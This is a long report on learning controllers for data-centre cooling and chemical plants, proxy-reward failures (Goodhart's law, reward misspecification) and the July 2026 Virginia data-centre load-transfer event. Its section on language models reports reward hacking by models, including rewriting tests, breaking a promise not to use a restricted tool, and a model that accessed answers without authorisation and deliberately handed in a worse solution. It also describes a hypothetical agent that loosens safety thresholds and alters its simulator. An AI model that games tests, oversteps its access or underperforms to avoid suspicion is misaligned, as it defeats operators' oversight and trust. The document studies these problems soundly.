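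Zhan and colleagues measured efficiency as the air-cooling units' energy divided by the servers' energy:

| Who controlled the units | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Old controllers, May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| New controller on 4 units, May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| New controller on 6 units, September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| New controller on all units, late October and November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The reductions range from 14 to 21%. The May figures are the fairest comparison because they come from five consecutive days with similar server loads. The largest savings, 20 and 21%, compare autumn days with those days in May, so a change in the water supply or the equipment could account for part of them. In a separate test, four units in Room B ran on the new controller for two weeks and then on the old one for two weeks. The new controller used less energy at every level of server load.

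The test rig allowed comparisons that would have been too risky in production. Each method ran the cooling for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Two other learning methods, CCA and CQL, saved energy but let the cold aisle overheat. An operator who looked only at the energy figures might have chosen one of them.

### What the 14 to 21% leaves out

Zhan and colleagues describe the saving as 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy, but that figure covers only the air-cooling units. It excludes the chillers, water pumps and cooling towers, which usually use far more energy. In Room A, the air-cooling units drew about 24 kW while the servers drew about 550 kW. The controller cut the units' power by roughly 4 kW, less than 1% of the servers' power.

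The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further, possibly because of the weights. The fan and valve terms each average one point, so slowing every fan by 10% improves the score by 0.27 points, while opening every valve 10% further worsens it by only 0.10. These point values come from the old averages, not from how much electricity the pumps and chillers use.

Zhan and colleagues looked for a knock-on effect by comparing the chilled-water pumps' speed and the temperature of the water entering the air units before and after the controller took over. Neither changed much. The steady pump speed is reassuring, but if the pumps also serve other rooms, a change in one room would barely affect it. The steady water temperature is weak evidence about the chillers, because their own controllers keep it steady by making them work harder when necessary.

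Power meters on the chillers and pumps would show whether that equipment used enough extra power to cancel the saving. If it used 100 kW to cool Room A, a 4% increase would be enough.

Like PUE, the ratio would look better if slower air units made the servers' own fans work harder. That probably didn't happen here, because the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the new controller.

### Google's safeguards

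Google gave its cooling software direct control in stages too. A system introduced in 2016 only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and carried out themselves. They found that this took too much effort, so in 2018 DeepMind announced a version that sends its own commands. It had eight safety mechanisms, including these:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
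- It checks the best remaining actions against a list of limits that the operators wrote.
- The data centre's local control system checks each command again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
- Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the site's ordinary rules take over.

The second check protects the site if the cloud software has a fault or a command gets corrupted on the way. It doesn't help with a limit that nobody thought of, because that limit will probably be missing from both lists.

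DeepMind also deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings. DeepMind still reported average savings of around 30% after a few months, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening exposes the software to conditions it has encountered less often, so a careful operator would treat it much like a new installation. The system had already surprised an experienced operator by using winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the total energy used for cooling.

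Rawat doesn't count this as a reinforcement-learning success, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The safeguards would be useful with either method.

### Purity and steam at a chemical plant

A chemical plant in Japan has one of the longest-running learning controllers in industry. The controller, from the automation company Yokogawa, operates two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. According to Yokogawa (2022), conventional controllers couldn't handle the task, so staff had been adjusting the valves by hand.

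Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the project's aim as "maximizing quality and energy savings". In distillation these often conflict, because more heat tends to give a purer product but uses more steam, and no controller can maximise both when they do. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* adds that changes in temperature and in the incoming material can affect both quality and energy use. With a shipment standard, the controller can treat the required purity as a limit and save steam once the product meets it. Yokogawa reports that the product met the standard and the column produced no off-specification butadiene, while steam use and CO<sub>2</sub> emissions fell by 40% compared with manual control.

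That is a comparison with people working valves by hand, who may well have used extra steam to be sure of the purity. A well-tuned automatic controller would have been harder to beat, if one had existed for this column. The published results also come from Yokogawa or, in Control Global's case, from coverage Yokogawa sponsored.

The company introduced the controller slowly. It tried the method on a training rig in 2019 and on a simulator of an entire plant in April 2020, according to JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine. After a 35-day field test, the controller ran the column for almost a year before the plant formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). It is still in routine use, which is stronger evidence of reliability than any of the tests.

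### Trying each action on a simulated plant

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a plant that live sensor readings keep up to date. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use one to test commands before they reach the equipment. Several trained policies each propose an action. The software simulates them all, replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one and selects the best. An engineer can then approve the action, change it or switch to a more cautious policy.

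They built a twin of a real data centre and compared their controllers with a standard rule-based one. A policy that controlled only the air-cooling units saved 3.08% of energy, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C and its humidity between 30 and 60%. The second policy made the water colder, so the chillers used more power, but the fans and pumps saved more than the chillers added. The energy total includes the chillers, so unlike Zhan and colleagues' ratio, it would have shown if a policy had merely moved load to them.

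However, the savings were simulated in the twin, not measured in the data centre. The twin's predictions of total cooling-plant power differed from the plant's records by 1.86% on average. That is a good match, but the records came from the old way of running the plant, and the new policies run it differently. The published accuracy figures also leave out the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities that the service limits apply to.

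A more basic weakness is that the same twin was used to train and test the policies. If it underestimates how hot one corner of the room gets, a policy can learn to save energy by cooling that corner too little, which is an example of reward hacking, and still pass the test. Testing the policies on a second, separately built model would be more likely to reveal the problem. So would comparing each prediction with sensor readings a few minutes later, and the old controller could take over when the gap grows.

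Human approval of each action is hard to sustain when a controller acts every five minutes, because an engineer would have 288 actions to review each day. Google's operators had already found it too much work to carry out recommendations by hand. People are more useful for reviewing unusual actions or approving a new policy before it runs.

### Language models as plant controllers

A language model can help build a controller without running the plant itself. In *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an operator's requirements into a reward formula. The software tests candidate formulas in simulation, under the mildest and most demanding expected conditions, and trains controllers with the best one. A second neural network learns from those controllers to produce a new one immediately when servers or temperature limits change.

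In a 40-day simulation with two such changes, breaches stayed near zero, while controllers that had to retrain for several days let temperatures go up to 4°C outside the limits. But Li and colleagues report breaches as time averages, so their result of less than 0.2°C across five types of control task doesn't rule out brief, larger breaches.

They advise against letting a language model choose the plant's settings directly, because it can invent facts and recommend risky actions. Human operators make dangerous mistakes too. Li and colleagues describe how someone misconfigured the chilled-water system during an upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023. The site overheated and banking services went down. A limit in the equipment can block a bad command from either a model or an operator.

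A language-model agent usually receives its limits as text, such as "never set the chilled water above 45°F". The text makes a forbidden command less likely but can't block it. The model may misinterpret the instruction, lose track of it during a long task or treat a case as an exception. A valve controller that rejects any setpoint above 45°F enforces the limit whatever command the model sends.

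The agent's tools matter as much as its instructions. Zhan and colleagues' policy can only set fan speeds and valve positions. A language-model agent with access to the building's software might also be able to recalibrate a sensor, edit the list of limits or log in to a maintenance page. It might do one of these things to get around a limit that kept it from finishing a task.

An operator who wants such an agent to adjust a plant can give it an account that can only submit setpoints to a separate program, which checks their range and how fast they change. The account shouldn't be able to alter that program, the sensors' calibration or the interlocks. If the agent needs a wider range, it can request one, and an engineer can decide whether the plant would tolerate it.

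## What happens when a strong optimiser is given the wrong proxy

A controller can obey every limit and still make a plant worse if the quantity it maximises is a poor proxy for what people want. PUE can improve while a site's electricity use rises, and an average carbon signal can lead an optimiser to raise emissions. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1984 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

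The local control loops in the cooling units on Google's server floor held the temperature of the outgoing air steady, as a proxy for the temperature in front of the servers. The two temperatures rose and fell together in the old records, but this correlation depended on fan speeds that nobody had varied much. An optimiser that is free to slow the fans could keep the outgoing air exactly on target and save a lot of energy while too little of that air reached the servers.

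Searching through many options causes a milder problem, even in familiar conditions. Suppose 100 settings would all draw 100 kW, and a model predicts the power of each with an independent error of about 2 kW. The lowest prediction will be about 95 kW on average, so the optimiser will choose a setting for a 5 kW saving that doesn't exist. With 100,000 settings, about as many as BCOOLER compared at each step, the false saving would be nearly 9 kW. The real effect is smaller because similar settings have similar errors. The false saving does no harm by itself, since the chosen setting is no worse than the others, but it becomes harmful when the largest errors occur in dangerous conditions, such as a hot day unlike any in the training data.

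### An aim that the objective leaves out

Suppose a plant has 12 units of cooling capacity. It gives *x* units to one server hall and *y* to another, and holds back *z* as thermal reserve, the spare cooling that would carry both halls through a chiller failure. The true value of an allocation is

$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} + \sqrt{z}, \qquad x + y + z = 12$$

The square roots make each extra unit worth less than the one before. Nobody measures the reserve, so the optimiser maximises only √*x* + √*y*.

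| *x*, *y*, *z* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Up to (4, 4, 4), every rise in the proxy is a real improvement, because the plant began with more reserve than it needed. A trial that ended there would show no flaw in the proxy. Beyond that point, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, slowly at first. Giving up the last 0.2 units of reserve causes more than a third of the fall.

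*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about *L* quantities, and the true value rises with each. The proxy includes only some of the quantities and rises with each one it includes. A physical constraint makes the quantities compete, as the 12 units do here, and the optimiser raises the proxy as high as it can.

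If this process settles at some point, every omitted quantity ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted quantity slightly, use the freed capacity to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a better score, so the process would not have settled yet.

Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. The plant in the example finishes only 5% below where it started, because the reserve can't go below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where an omitted quantity can fall much further. For any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true value below that level if two conditions hold. The first is that the set of states that are both physically possible and at least that good is compact, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Diminishing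 returns like those in the example help to make this true. The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough. Wear on equipment comes closer to meeting this condition than an empty tank does, because damage and repair bills can keep growing.

In the model, the optimiser can move each quantity separately, apart from the shared constraint. In a real plant, quantities are physically linked, so improving one sometimes improves another that the objective omits, as when Meta's controller saved water by moving less air. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser continues until it can improve the objective no further, whereas most plant controllers work within narrow ranges. Reviewers at NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, also questioned how far its results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem is best read as a warning about what to expect when someone widens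 a controller's ranges without changing its objective.

### Nine flawed rewards in simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how optimisers of ordinary strength behave with flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained controllers of different sizes on each reward. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the controllers on the true aim of each task.

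They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A reward has the wrong weight if it includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. It has the wrong concept if it uses a different quantity in place of the aim, and the wrong scope if it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind | Did larger networks do worse on the true aim? |
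|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid rules | Penalty for illness too small | Weight | No |
| Covid rules | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
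| Atari game | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Weight | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The best-known result comes from the third row. The controller drove some of the cars that were joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 100 km/h, and one merging car would slow them all to 85. If it merges, the 21 cars average 85 km/h. If it stops on the ramp, they average about 95, so stopping gives a higher reward even though the car's passengers never reach their destination.

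Checking beforehand whether the proxy correlated with the true aim would have missed most of the problems. The correlation was positive in nearly every case, and often strong, even for controllers that had learned to exploit the proxy. The sudden drops also make it unsafe to extrapolate from smaller controllers. When Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

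The researchers chose which flaws to test, so five harmful rewards out of nine isn't an estimate of how often flawed rewards cause harm. One of the five is also debatable. The larger insulin controllers reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and count as worse only because the true aim in that test was to minimise the patient's costs. One of the four harmless cases looks less harmless with more training, because the Atari controller with too small a penalty for jerky movement improved on the true aim at first, then got worse. In the other Atari case, larger networks scored better on both the true aim and the proxy, although some controllers exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

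All three flaws can occur in a cooling plant. A reward can give one hot rack too little weight against fan power, use PUE as a proxy for energy, or count savings in only part of a building, as in Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation. Some current designs still leave a lot out. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) gives a data-centre controller a reward with two terms, one for cooling power and one for how far two server zones stray outside 20 to 26°C. It has no term for the servers' own fans, water or thermal reserve. After scaling, the power term has 200 times the coefficient of the temperature term. Whether that is too much depends on the constants used for scaling. If the temperature constant were 10°C, running both zones 5°C too hot would lower the reward no more than using an extra 0.5% of maximum cooling power.

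### When to stop optimising

If the true value rises before it falls, an operator could stop optimising at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when an operator can do this without measuring the true value directly. They generated many small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, each with a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They optimised each proxy harder and harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting even small falls.

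Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so every possible policy is a point in a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in that space. The optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then moves along that face.

In a flat-map version of the walk, the true aim is due north and the proxy points north-east, 45° away, so walking north-east also makes progress north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 20° south of east. Following it eastwards still raises the proxy, at 42% of the earlier rate, but every step leads further south. In the real problem, the proxy's rate of gain tends to fall at each new face, so a falling rate is a useful warning.

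Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule. Let *θ* be the largest angle that the operator believes could separate the proxy from the true aim. Stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible rate of gain}$$

With *θ* at 45°, the threshold is 71% of the steepest rate, so the walker stops at the fence. An operator who trusted the proxy to within 10° would continue until the rate fell below 17% of the steepest rate.

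The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it can stop the walker unnecessarily because it uses only the size of the angle, not its direction. If the true aim had been due east, which is also 45° from the proxy, following the fence would have taken the walker almost directly that way, and there would have been no reason to stop. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the simulated world. Since most experiments had no fall to prevent, that is a large loss to accept to protect an energy bill, but it could be reasonable where a fall would wreck equipment.

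The operator also has to supply *θ*. If the true angle is larger than *θ*, the rule may give no protection. Estimating the angle requires evaluating a sample of policies against the true aim, perhaps by asking experts to judge them, which is hard for an aim that nobody has thought of.

### Language models that aim at the grader

Much of the recent evidence on flawed rewards comes from language models. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort such behaviour by what the model exploits. A model may pad its answers because graders favour long ones, invent reasoning to support a guess, or exploit the biases of an automated judge. In the most extreme cases, it alters the test itself, for example by rewriting the checks that its code has to pass.

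A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. If it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, it is indistinguishable from a model with the intended aims as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are swapped.

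Each copy then had a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, after promising a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A blog post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The method also gave the expected result on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. That model's coding style shifted with the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for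 the unmodified model.

These models had implanted false beliefs and lacked the safety training that released models get, so the percentages don't predict how a commercial product would behave. The trend is still worrying because it appeared during ordinary training for capability. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to a task's answers and handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

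A network that maps temperatures to fan speeds has no representation of a grader, so this problem doesn't arise for it. It could arise for a language-model agent that runs a plant's software. Good behaviour in an acceptance test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, particularly if the agent could detect that it was being tested.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a utility has a very capable coding agent maintain its grid management software. The utility rewards the agent for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic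 blackout grows.

They accept that most reward hacking so far has been benign and that a designer can usually patch any one loophole, but they argue that there are too many loopholes to patch in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unattainable. They argue that this total is impractically large for an agent with a huge range of possible actions.

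The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the others, or only about a fixed group of similar ones. This fits an open-ended coding agent much better than a cooling plant, where a single limit on air temperature rules out a vast number of bad outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also treat random behaviour as harmless, since an agent that types nonsense won't get its code accepted, but random commands to valves and compressors can do damage. Their result is therefore a reason to worry mainly about agents that can rewrite a plant's software, and much less about controllers that choose among a dozen setpoints.

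### Cases from working plants

None of the published accounts of the best-documented learning controllers in working plants describes a controller that improved its score by doing worse on its real aim. These controllers are BCOOLER at its two sites, the controller in Zhan and colleagues' Chinese data centre, Google's cooling system and Yokogawa's distillation column controller. But this is a handful of plants, and incident databases or the trade press may hold cases that research papers don't, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show how often this happens.

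Two episodes come close to being examples of this. A pipe sensor may have read too low, so BCOOLER may have exceeded its water-temperature limit while appearing to meet it. Google's scheduler moved computing jobs using average carbon intensity. Using that signal raised emissions at one site in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but it is unknown whether Google's scheduler ever raised emissions.

The lack of cases has several plausible explanations. One is that most plant controllers have few ways to misbehave. Yokogawa's controls two valves, and Zhan and colleagues' controls fans and valves but has no access to sensors or servers. Pan and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their traffic simulation. When the controller could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed about the same but the true result got worse.

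Tight limits probably help too. BCOOLER had 83 of them and mostly evaluated small changes. Luo and colleagues also compared its decisions with the old controller's often enough to have a fair chance of noticing a strange strategy.

Short trials can explain only part of the lack of reported failures. A three-month trial may miss a rare combination of weather and load, but Yokogawa's controller has been in routine use since 2023. Poor reporting may explain more, because the companies that sell or run these systems write most of the accounts and have little reason to publish failures.

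Another possible, simpler explanation is that nobody measured the aims that suffered. Luo and colleagues didn't count the power of the building's air fans, and Zhan and colleagues didn't meter the chillers. A controller that saved 4 kW on metered equipment but wasted 5 kW on unmetered equipment would appear in the literature as a success. Narrow controls and tight limits are good explanations for the absence of disasters, but missing meters seem a likelier explanation for the lack of reported small losses.

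### Three remedies

The obvious remedy is to add the missing aim to the objective. In the example with 12 units of cooling, the optimiser finds the best allocation once the objective includes √*z*. A limit on the reserve works nearly as well, even if it isn't exact. Requiring a reserve of at least 4 units gives the best result, and any minimum between 2 and 6 units gives a true value within 2% of the best. This is encouraging for engineers who know that an aim matters but can't say how much weight to give it.

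However, people can't add an aim they haven't thought of, and the aims that most need attention change as the optimiser works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare aims by the value of a little more of each, relative to the capacity it uses. At the start of the example, another unit of capacity is worth about 0.50 in a server hall and 0.16 as reserve, so a proxy that covers only the halls is a good choice. At (4, 4, 4), another unit is worth 0.25 in any of the three. At (5, 5, 2), another unit is worth more as reserve than in a hall, so the proxy should include the reserve.

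They prove that a person who keeps updating the proxy in this way can get steady improvement, provided the optimiser does not waste resources, change things faster than the person reviews them, or interfere with the updates. If the optimiser might break the first condition by throwing away a lot of reserve for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately.

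A second remedy limits how far the optimiser may depart from known practice. In its strictest form, it forbids any change to the aims the proxy omits, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it can also prevent all progress. With the reserve fixed at 10, the two halls have 2 units to share, and (1, 1) is already the best split, so the plant stays at 5.16 when it could have reached 6.

Softer versions penalise unfamiliar behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse one in which the optimiser chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies to maximise

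$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy}] - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is a distribution over known, safe policies, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much *P* differs from *P*<sub>0</sub>, and *λ* sets how strongly the optimiser pursues the proxy. They prove that a proxy can be chosen, even a very crude one, so that some value of *λ* gives better results than the safe policies alone. The theorem doesn't identify that value, so an operator has to find it by raising *λ* gradually and checking the results. The penalty measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how much damage it can do, so if operators have often relaxed an alarm threshold, a controller that imitates them can relax it with little penalty.

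Google's narrow initial operating range and Zhan and colleagues' preference for recorded actions both put the same idea into practice. This approach suits a plant well because the old way of running it is usually safe and well understood. But it gives up savings and preserves any flaws in how the old controller ran the plant.

The third remedy is to stop early. In the square-root example, the true value stays above its starting level until the reserve drops to about 0.08 units, so an operator could stop at almost any point and still be better off than at the start. An operator would not have that leeway with Pan and colleagues' traffic controllers, because their behaviour worsened abruptly. Stopping is also harder to apply to a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained every day and had no natural end point. There, stopping would mean freezing the policy or not widening its range.

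For most plants, limits on the aims people can name and a narrow operating range that widens in steps seem more worthwhile than a formal stopping rule. Both require occasional measurements of something outside the objective. For example, an operator can test thermal reserve by shutting down a chiller on a mild day, with staff ready to restart it, and timing how long the rooms take to warm up. If that time has fallen from 20 minutes to 12 since the optimiser took over, part of the energy saving came from reducing the reserve, and the operator can decide whether 12 minutes is still long enough to start a spare chiller.

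## Harm to others outside the optimiser's boundary

A reduced thermal reserve eventually harms the plant's owner, who therefore has a reason to measure it. Harms to other people are easier to overlook, because a site can meet all its own targets while those harms grow. A large data centre can affect its neighbours through grid voltage and frequency, air quality and electricity bills.

The largest recent case began on the morning of 22 July 2026, when data centres in Northern Virginia moved about 3.8 GW of load from the grid to backup power, most of it within about a minute. Ordinary protection settings triggered the switch, not learned optimisers. These settings covered each site's own servers but not the grid, and many of the objectives in earlier sections have the same gap.

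### The morning of 22 July

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's timeline and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m. a wire on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts incorrectly and the joint overheated. The short circuit lowered the voltage nearby until breakers disconnected the line two or three AC cycles later, at most a twentieth of a second. The breakers then reconnected the line several times, as they should, because many faults clear by themselves. This one had not cleared, so each attempt caused another voltage dip.

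Data centres monitor the grid for such dips. When a dip looks dangerous, batteries power the servers while diesel generators start, and the site then runs on its own power. The first sites to do this removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage, which led other sites to disconnect a further 1,099 MW.

The grid's frequency rose from about 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz because power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using. PJM told plants to cut their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Dominion's equipment and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks and connecting reactors. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

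The power disturbance affected people who had nothing to do with the data centres. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported flickering lights and strange noises from air conditioners and refrigerators in Northern Virginia. A company with sensors in homes measured the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the loss was "more than 3 gigawatts", and several other figures have circulated since. The figures differ only because they measure different things.

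| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | PJM's operations data on the day, as Reuters reported them |
| 2,970 MW | The first wave alone |
| 4,069 MW | Both waves added together |
| 3,779 MW | Net fall in demand across all of PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Net fall in Dominion's zone between two readings a minute apart |

The two waves add up to more than either net fall, perhaps because some load had already returned or other demand had risen. The timing is less certain because Dominion's log records the second wave at 7:57:40, while PJM's readings show nearly the whole fall by 7:56:45.

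It is hard to say how close this came to a blackout. PJM said on the day that its reliability had not suffered, but in November, when it was asking for new rules, its news site called the sudden transfers serious threats to the grid's reliability and safety. The small frequency rise and the time operators had to spare support the calmer description. The trend is more worrying. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* lists two earlier events of about 1,500 MW each in the same zone, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025. Shi and Yan note that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, has recorded more than 30 unplanned losses of data-centre load since 2023.

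### Why each site left

The 2024 event began similarly. A permanent fault on a 230 kV line and the attempts to reconnect it caused six dips in 82 seconds. Savalia (2026) recounts in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that NERC traced the loss to protection on the customers' side, including schemes that count disturbances. A typical scheme tolerates two dips but treats a third within a minute as a grid failure and moves the site to backup power. Staff then had to reconnect the sites by hand, which took hours.

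Counting may have contributed in 2026 too. Dominion's log lists the original fault and five reconnection attempts, which makes six disturbances in 81 seconds. The first wave came at 7:56:33, eight seconds after the third disturbance and three seconds after the fourth. This timing would fit a counting scheme, but neither PJM nor Dominion has published the sites' settings. PJM says only that the cause was probably how the sites respond to abnormal voltage.

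Leaving the grid is a sensible choice for the site. Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs on diesel for half an hour and the fuel costs $20,000 more than grid power. If an outage would cost it $1 million, leaving saves money on average whenever staying connected carries more than a 2% chance of an outage. This calculation leaves out harm to other customers. Cutting off 1,000 MW of their demand for an hour would do about $36 million of harm at the value of lost load that Texas uses, and almost none of it would appear in the data centre's accounts.

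Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* describes the 2024 event as data centres keeping themselves online at a risk to everyone else's supply. One site disconnecting from the grid would have done little harm, but many sites with similar settings disconnected together in response to the same voltage dips.

### How long a load must stay connected

A ride-through requirement sets how long a load must stay connected when voltage or frequency is abnormal. Wind and solar plants needed similar rules earlier. They used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the inverters, so PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines in 2019.

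PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, proposed these minimum times for data centres and similar loads of 50 MW or more:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Continuous |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

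In July, the breakers cleared each short circuit in a twentieth of a second, so even the deepest dip would have ended well within the shortest of these times. The frequency never came near the limits of the 58.8 to 61.2 Hz range in which a site must stay on indefinitely.

A site could stay connected while drawing almost nothing, so the draft limits how it can reduce its power. During a dip, a site may reduce its power in proportion to the voltage, or further if the voltage is below half of normal. It must be back to at least 90% of its earlier power within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because a certain number of dips have occurred. If the equipment needs such a scheme, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 and 2026 faults would both have only just fitted within that allowance.

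Carrying the servers through the dips takes little energy. If a 100 MW site had to ride through six two-second dips with its batteries carrying the full load, it would use about 330 kWh, or 4% of what a five-minute battery holds. The larger burdens are likely to be new settings, extra battery wear, replacement of equipment that can't cope, and the risk that the seventh dip is the start of a real outage. The draft doesn't estimate these.

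The requirements for cooling are more lenient. Chillers, pumps and fans may disconnect whenever the voltage falls below 35% of normal, and their power then doesn't count towards the 90%. This allowance is reasonable for motors, but the servers have to return to nearly full power within two seconds, while a chiller may need several minutes to restart. Until it does, the site depends on its thermal reserve. An optimiser that has used the reserve to save energy makes ride-through more dangerous for the site and gives the operator a reason to want more sensitive protection settings.

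### Where the rules stand

As of early December 2026, no federal standard sets a minimum ride-through time for data centres. In March, NERC approved a project to write standards for computing loads, and it planned to file the first of them by the end of the year. Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, made that deadline binding. Its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) requires NERC to file the first set by 31 December and a plan for the next by 1 March 2027.

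NERC (2026) drafted three new standards covering connection studies and modelling data; operating data and communications; and protection and disturbance monitoring. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final ballot by mid-October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

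This first set leaves out minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects a NERC standard to include in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* says a draft NERC paper recommends starting from the rules Texas recently adopted. Better data and models will help grid operators predict the next mass disconnection, but they don't require any site to stay connected.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 16 January 2027 for PJM's own rules. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within a year of that date or of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, so much of the future load would have to meet the rules from the start. If FERC approves the proposal on that timetable, many existing sites could still keep their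 present settings through 2027, although the September draft included a shorter, 90-day deadline for any site that PJM finds is contributing to instability.

### Power swings during AI training

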